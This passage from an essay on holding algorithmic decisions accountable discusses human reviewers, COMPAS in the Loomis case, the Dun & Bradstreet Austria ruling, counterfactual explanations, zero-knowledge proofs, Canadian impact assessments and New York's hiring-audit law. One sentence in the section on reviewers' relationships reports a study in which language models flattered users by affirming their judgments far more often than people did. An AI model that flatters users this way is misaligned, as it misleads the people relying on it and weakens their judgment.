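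Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use the technology. Disciplining a careless detective was compatible with that view, but it was a mistake to stop there. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, makes a similar argument about people who check posts for social media companies. Software chooses which posts they see, and company policy determines which boxes they tick. They are supposed to take responsibility for the result but have little power over it.

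### The people around the reviewer

Laws and experiments usually deal with one reviewer checking one machine. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on how the professionals who use a system relate to one another, to its developers and to the people their decisions affect. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing develops through networks of people working together. If so, a caseworker who is trained but then left to review cases alone will not become a good overseer.

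Banks fears that AI will weaken these relationships. A confident score or a fluent draft may make a professional less likely to consult a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that flattered them. A caseworker who checks her doubts with a chatbot may become less used to being told she is wrong.

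The benefits office shows why contact with other people could matter. A caseworker who sees one doubled income knows only that the file is odd, but three who compare notes over lunch may realise that all their odd files come from people with four-weekly pay. Someone must then tell the developer, who can correct the formula for everyone. Phoning a claimant might reveal the problem even sooner. Banks also wants developers to study how professionals work, not just interview a few of them.

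Her essay offers a theory supported by research on expertise, but it does not measure whether offices with closer working relationships catch more errors. An agency could test this by giving some teams a weekly meeting with the developer and comparing their results with those of other teams. Close relationships can also spread bad habits, and the Dutch investigators who stopped payments to whole groups of parents worked in teams.

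### How to tell whether a review is real

Green reports that European and British regulatory guidance treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. But the right rate of disagreement depends on how often the software is wrong. If it errs in 2 per cent of cases, a perfect reviewer would overrule it in 2 per cent. In the benefits office, where 4,900 of the 6,500 flags are wrong, a perfect caseworker would dismiss about 75 per cent. A caseworker who dismissed 10 per cent would look independent, yet at least 4,250 people who owed nothing would still lose their payments. An office could also meet any required rate of disagreement by dismissing flags at random.

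A better approach is to check whether the reviewer could have changed the result for a good reason. To do that, she needs enough time, the relevant information, the authority to overrule the software and protection from punishment for overruling it. An office can test each of these. If any is missing, it should treat the decision as automated and give people the rights that apply to automated decisions.

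The office can record how long caseworkers spend on each file and compare it with how long a careful official needs without the software. The benefits software leaves caseworkers 6,500 of 100,000 claimants to review. Spending 30 minutes on each would take 3,250 hours, or roughly a year's work for two full-time caseworkers. Spending four minutes on each would take about 430 hours, so rushing saves the office less than two salaries. Clyde argues that automation would be unnecessary if there were enough workers to review decisions properly, but this overlooks systems that narrow down the work.

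**Information.** The office can also use the test files that measure caseworkers' error rates to find out what caseworkers lack. If caseworkers catch many more errors with unlimited time, the normal pace is the problem. If they still miss the errors, the office can add the pay slips to another batch. A clear improvement would show that the usual summary leaves out information they need.

**Authority.** A caseworker's decision to dismiss a flag should take effect without anyone else's permission. The office can count how many dismissals need a supervisor's approval and how many a supervisor later reverses. Supervisors can cancel many of the decisions in which officers depart from a tool, as happened in the American immigration case.

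**Staff face no penalty for overruling the software.** A target such as the one managers allegedly set for nH Predict would fail this test. Subtler penalties show up in appraisals, promotions and workloads, so the office should compare these for staff who often overrule the software and staff who seldom do, taking into account how often each group was right. Paperwork can be a penalty too. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override but not for agreement, which makes agreeing quicker. The office could instead ask for written reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those in which the caseworker agreed with the software.

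## Which arrangements make an algorithmic output answerable?

An office can test its reviewers thoroughly without sharing the results with outsiders. To hold the office accountable for an output, an outsider needs information about the decision, a way to challenge it and some prospect of consequences. These correspond to the three stages of accountability in Bovens's account. Most current arrangements provide information but little opportunity for challenge and little prospect of consequences.

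### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The presentence report included scores from the COMPAS tool, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

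Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, treats the weights in its formula as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) nevertheless allowed judges to consider the score, partly because Loomis could check its inputs. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including his number of arrests (12). He could correct a wrong answer, or argue that other facts made the score misleading. But he could not argue that the formula gave too much weight to his criminal history, because he did not know what that weight was.

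The judges knew no more than Loomis did about how COMPAS worked. Loomis believed that it counted gender as a cause of crime, while the state said that it only compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court approved the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate, but did not establish whose account was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". At the hearing, the judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about the tool.

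The court did set conditions. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains the scores must also carry five warnings:

- Northpointe keeps its weights secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
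- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population.
- Its designers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns to be careful, but not how careful to be. If a black defendant scores eight out of ten, the judge still cannot tell whether the score should be a seven or a four. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. An outsider could hardly check whether a judge had relied on it, since a judge who had could still write down other reasons.

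The court observed that judges and correctional officers had often decided on treatment and supervision by intuition or habit. This is a fair point, since a hunch is no easier to cross-examine than a trade secret. But the case had consequences only for Loomis, whose sentence stood. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article on the case, argues that the court failed to protect due process.

### A phone contract in Vienna

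The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view of trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the company said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

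The court held that EU data protection law gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Austrian court could, however, accept an explanation of how much a change in CK's data would have changed the result.

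If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. An independent body can therefore examine the formula even if CK never does. In Wisconsin, neither Loomis nor the judges who ruled on his appeal could examine it.

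The two cases are only partly comparable. Loomis relied on a constitutional right to due process, and the judge gave several reasons for the sentence. CK relied on a statute about personal data, and the right she won covers decisions that count as solely automated under Article 22.

CK's case also shows how slowly such a right can work. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained its assessment, and that judgment became final. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the judgment then decided that the company had already done enough, although it had told CK nothing new. More than five years after the ruling, the courts were still working out what explanation the company owed her, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

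### What would have had to be different?

The explanation that the Austrian court could accept resembles one that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have produced a different decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. The bank can keep its formula secret, and the applicant doesn't need to understand it.

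To find such a statement, a computer looks for an altered record *x′* that gets the desired score *y′* and stays as close as possible to the person's real record *x*. It searches for the *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

Here *f* is the scoring formula and *d* is the distance between the two records. *λ* controls how much it matters to hit the target, and the computer raises it until the altered record scores close enough to *y′*. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each fact by how much that fact typically varies from person to person, then adding up the results.

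Suppose that the hypothetical benefits office used a formula simple enough to write down:

score = 20 + (rise in monthly income ÷ £25) + 9 × (recent house moves).

The part-time worker's income seems to rise by £1,200 in the month with two pay days, and she has moved house twice. Her score is 20 + 48 + 18 = 86, above the cut-off of 80. She would have kept her payment if the apparent rise had been £1,050 (a score of 80) or if she had moved only once (a score of 77).

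The office's choice of distance measure determines which of these she hears about. If income typically changes by £100 and the number of house moves typically varies by one, the £150 difference in income counts as 1.5 and the difference of one move counts as 1. The move is the smaller change, so the letter says she would have kept her payment if she had moved house once instead of twice. If income typically changed by £200, the £150 would count as only 0.75, and the letter would mention her income instead.

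Both letters would be true, but only the one about income would prompt her to look for her pay slips. Neither would mention four-weekly pay, because the formula has no variable for it. Wachter and colleagues hope that counterfactuals will help people check their data for mistakes. They can do so when the explanation happens to name the incorrect fact. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) consider them an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

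A counterfactual explanation can also hide discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race, using data known to produce bias against black students. They then computed what would have had to be different for each of five students to get the average prediction. The three white students needed only a different exam score, while the two black students needed a higher score and would also have had to be white. A white student who saw only her own explanation would have had no sign that race affected anyone's prediction.

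Huang and Grote distinguish two reasons a person might want an explanation. Someone who wants a better result next time needs to know what she can change, such as her work experience. Someone who wants to overturn this decision needs to know whether it depended on something that should not have counted, which is often something she cannot change, such as her race or age. One explanation will therefore seldom serve both purposes. In their example, a job applicant called Kenji would have succeeded if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. An employer that truthfully tells him only about the experience still conceals his best ground for complaint.

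Giving people every relevant counterfactual is impractical, because an employer would have to test combinations of characteristics as well as each one alone. A woman who isn't white might still be denied an interview if only her race or only her gender were different, but get one if she were a white man. Ten characteristics with one alternative each would produce 1,023 explanations.

Huang and Grote propose instead that people should be able to ask the system a limited number of their own questions. An adviser could re-enter the part-time worker's record with the same annual pay spread evenly over the months. If the flag disappeared, she would have good evidence that the dates of her pay had caused it. Under Huang and Grote's standard, she could contest the decision with evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, without proving that the office must restore her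 payment. Whether the review changes anything depends on who conducts it. Neither Huang and Grote, who make a philosophical argument, nor Wachter and colleagues, who ran computer tests, measured whether people with counterfactuals win more challenges.

### A rule in a sealed envelope

An explanation can be clear and untrue. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting did not fit the rating that cost CK her contract, and she could not check it. Joshua Kroll and colleagues described a partial remedy in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article. With their method, an agency can prove that it applied a rule it had fixed in advance, without revealing the rule. In the benefits office, it would work like this:

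1. Before scoring anyone, the office settles its formula and cut-off, which together form the rule *R*. It picks a long random number *k* and feeds both into a one-way function *H*, which produces a short string of characters, *c* = *H*(*R*, *k*).
2. The office publishes *c*, which cryptographers call a commitment. Nobody can work backwards from *c* to the rule. But if the office later lowered the cut-off from 80 to 75, the new rule would not match the published string.
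3. The office makes a similar commitment to the data it holds about each claimant.
4. With each decision, it issues a mathematical proof that the rule behind *c*, applied to this claimant's data, gives this result.
5. The claimant or her adviser checks the proof with public software. If the office used a different rule for her, the check fails.
6. In a dispute, a court can order the office to show *R* and *k* to a judge in private. The judge recomputes *c*. If it matches, she has the rule that the office committed itself to, and not one that somebody wrote for the hearing.

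The proof in the fourth step is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets people verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, secretly swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Each time he does this, a friend who can see the colours tells him whether he swapped them. Someone guessing would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts, so the man becomes convinced that the balls differ, but he never learns which one is red.

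The method shows that the office was consistent, not that it acted justly or lawfully. If the rule stops the payment of anyone whose monthly income rises by £1,000, the part-time worker will receive a valid proof that the office treated her like everyone else. A rule that excluded an ethnic group would pass the same check, as would Robodebt, which applied the same unlawful averaging method to everybody. The proof also takes the recorded data as given, so it cannot reveal that an employer typed in the wrong wage.

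An agency can prove more about its rule if lawmakers state a requirement precisely in advance, for example that race must not be an input. But a formula can disadvantage a racial group without using race, and people don't agree on a precise definition of fairness. The method is most useful against officials who might make an exception for a friend or rewrite a rule after a complaint. It also suits lotteries for school places or visas, where applicants mainly want to know that nobody rigged the draw. It remains largely a research proposal, and for a large model, producing the proof can take far more computing than making the decision.

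### Canada's questionnaire

Checking the rule before anyone applies it could catch problems that a proof of consistency would miss. Canada's federal agencies must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated decision system. Officials answer a questionnaire, and their score places the system at one of four impact levels. Systems at higher levels need stronger safeguards.

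Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined the assessment of software that the immigration department uses for visitor visa applications from abroad. The software sorts applications by complexity and can find some applicants eligible without an officer, but it cannot refuse anyone. Officers make the final decision on every application, and the department does not tell them which rules the software used.

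The assessment contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it, but only nine of the risk questions ask for a long written answer. The department reported bias tests, audit trails and a log of when staff overrode the software, but repeatedly noted that many of these documents were not public. The system scored at the second level on the questionnaire, which means moderate and reversible effects. The department rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none.

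Canada's National Research Council also reviewed the software. It praised the department for using a decision tree, a model made of branching questions that people can follow, but recommended trying more complex models. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. Concern for explanation therefore affected the design, but the department already had the tree before the review and rejected the reviewers' suggestion, so this is not evidence that the process improved the system.

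Das and colleagues studied applicants' views by collecting 3,227 posts from five Reddit discussion groups. About 5 per cent of the posts concerned visitor visas. One person wrote about a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada. The friend had reported C$1,500 in funds, but the refusal letter said his finances were insufficient. "Is this not enough?" the writer asked. Other applicants compared waiting times because the official estimate could approach 400 days and told them little about their own cases. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her when her baby arrived in November, and worried that another refusal would harm their future chances.

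The posts show that the department's documents did not answer applicants' questions, but they are weaker evidence against the software. Officers wrote the refusals, so the traveller with C$1,500 was complaining about an unexplained human decision. Lawyers have linked generic refusals to Chinook, a separate Microsoft Excel tool that the department uses to condense applications into summaries, though the department says Chinook makes no decisions. The complaint about waiting is more relevant to the software, because sorting applications affects who waits longest, and a visa that arrives after the birth or the wedding is of little use.

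Das and colleagues compared official documents with what people wrote online, which cannot show whether the assessment changed any decision. To find that out, researchers would need to compare a system's design before and after its assessment, or compare agencies that had to complete one with similar agencies that did not. On the evidence so far, the questionnaire gives auditors and researchers a good deal of information but gives applicants no way to dispute the department's answers.

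### Public registers

A public register lists the algorithms that public bodies use, usually with each one's purpose and a contact. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched registers in 2020, and the Dutch national government followed in 2022. Britain made entries compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but compliance was slow. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the British register held only 33 records in January.

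Algorithm registers are cheap, and they can help people who already suspect something is wrong. A welfare adviser who sees several strange letters from one office could check whether it uses a score, even if the letters don't mention one. But an entry does not oblige anyone to answer her questions, and there is little evidence that registers have led agencies to change their decisions.

### Auditing hiring software in New York

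Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups:

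impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 100 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women, the selection rates are 25 and 20 per cent, and the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under other discrimination laws.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. New York City's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment or carries more weight than anything else in the decision, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing is breaking the law or has concluded that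 the law does not apply to it.

Enforcement did not fill the gap. In December 2025, auditors for the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency also relied on complaints, but candidates are unlikely to complain if nobody has told them that software rejected them.

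These findings concern paperwork, so they don't show whether the law changed whom anyone hired. Some employers may have quietly dropped a biased tool to avoid publishing a bad result, a success that no search of websites could detect. But the law gives employers little reason to change, because it lets them decide whether it covers them, sets no standard for the result and depends on complaints from people who lack the facts.

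### Courts, compensation and withdrawal

Stronger evidence of changed behaviour comes from cases where someone could force an agency to stop. Britain's Home Office used software that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. Two campaign groups, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, challenged its lawfulness through judicial review. In August 2020, before a judge heard the case, the department agreed to stop using the software. Earlier that year, a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to find possible fraud. The court held that the law did too little to protect private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

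Both challenges targeted a whole system, so they helped people who had never complained. But the Home Office conceded early, so no judge ruled on its software, and other departments learned little about what the law required. Judicial review needs a claimant with a lawyer and money. A court will usually decide whether the benefits office had the power to set a cut-off of 80, not whether 80 was a sensible number.

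An agency can withdraw an algorithm without being sued. Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to choose welfare applications for investigation, found bias in it and adjusted it. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city then ran a pilot on real applications in 2023. Bias appeared again in a different form, the model did no better than caseworkers, and the city abandoned it. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of an agency's own test changing its decision. The city had paid for the test before it depended on the software, and it had officials willing to accept a bad result.

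For people whom a system has already harmed, compensation matters most. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and the previous rules from 1985 still apply to older products.

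The directive also deals with the problem that Loomis and CK faced. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence while protecting its trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

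This would do little for the part-time worker. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, such as a stopped payment. A patient injured because defective software caused her to be sent home too early would have a much better claim. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to help people sue over AI when someone was at fault, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A wronged claimant therefore still depends mostly on national law and on the agency that made the decision.

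### Who would do what in the benefits office

No single body could make the benefits office answer for its software. The office holds the records but has an interest in defending itself, the tribunal sees only the people who appeal, and parliament has no time for individual files. A workable scheme would give each a duty it can perform and have another body check that it does.

| Duty | Who performs it | Who checks |
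|---|---|---|
| Tell the claimant which facts raised her score, and wait for her reply before stopping payment | Agency | Tribunal |
| Keep the formula, the data and the caseworker's screen as they were on the day | Agency | Tribunal |
| Give the formula and test results to a regulator in confidence, and send a witness when a tribunal asks | Vendor, under its contract | Data protection authority |
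| Publish the cut-off and expected errors, and defend them | Minister | Parliamentary committee |
| Recheck a random sample of flags, including those that nobody appealed | National audit office | Parliamentary committee |
| Restore wrongly stopped payments and report repeated errors | Tribunal | Higher court |
| Suspend the software if errors pass a published limit | Minister | Court, on judicial review |
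| Find and repay others with the same problem | Agency | Ombudsman |

Under this scheme, the office would write to the part-time worker before stopping any payment, to tell her that her income seemed to have doubled in one month. She would then send in her pay slips. If the caseworker ignored them, the tribunal could see exactly what had been on the caseworker's screen. The duty to find others in her position matters because most claimants with four-weekly pay will never appeal.

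The random sample would take less work than the other parts, and it would reveal errors that appeals miss. Spending an hour on each, one auditor could check 100 randomly chosen flags in about three weeks. Since about three in four flags are wrong, the auditor would probably find between 66 and 84 wrong ones.

Other duties cost more. If the office must wait for a reply before stopping a payment, it will keep overpaying some people in the meantime and won't recover all of the money. Vendors will charge more if they have to send witnesses and open their formulas to a regulator. Detailed explanations can also help cheats. A claimant who learns that a rise of £1,050 passes but one of £1,200 does not may report the smaller figure. The office could limit this risk by explaining to the claimant the facts in her own case and giving the exact weights only to the regulator and the tribunal.

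Small organizations are also less able to bear the costs. Albiston and colleagues report that large companies build their own tools for complying with privacy rules, while smaller ones that cannot afford this ignore the rules. A national benefits agency could afford this scheme, but a small town that uses software to allocate a few hundred school places probably could not. The town might do better with a published rule that parents can check by hand.

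### When paperwork replaces scrutiny

A more serious objection is that documentation can replace the scrutiny it was meant to support. The symbolic compliance that Albiston and colleagues describe is one form of this. An official who has completed 106 questions may feel that someone has examined the system. The five warnings in Wisconsin carry the same risk, because a judge can read them, use the score as before and issue a sentence that is harder to appeal.

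Getting rid of the documents would make matters worse. De Liban would have had a much weaker case against the Arkansas home-care algorithm without its code and handbook. The records that helped him described how the system worked in particular cases. Statements that an agency takes fairness seriously, or has consulted stakeholders, would not have helped him.

Before requiring a document, lawmakers can therefore ask who will read it and what they can do about a bad answer. If nobody has to read it, or the reader can only file it, the agency would do better to spend its time checking cases. An impact assessment is more effective if the agency must state a limit in advance and suspend the system when it exceeds that limit. If the benefits office had promised to stop using its software once a random sample showed that more than half of its flags were wrong, it would almost certainly have stopped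 after checking the first 100 files.
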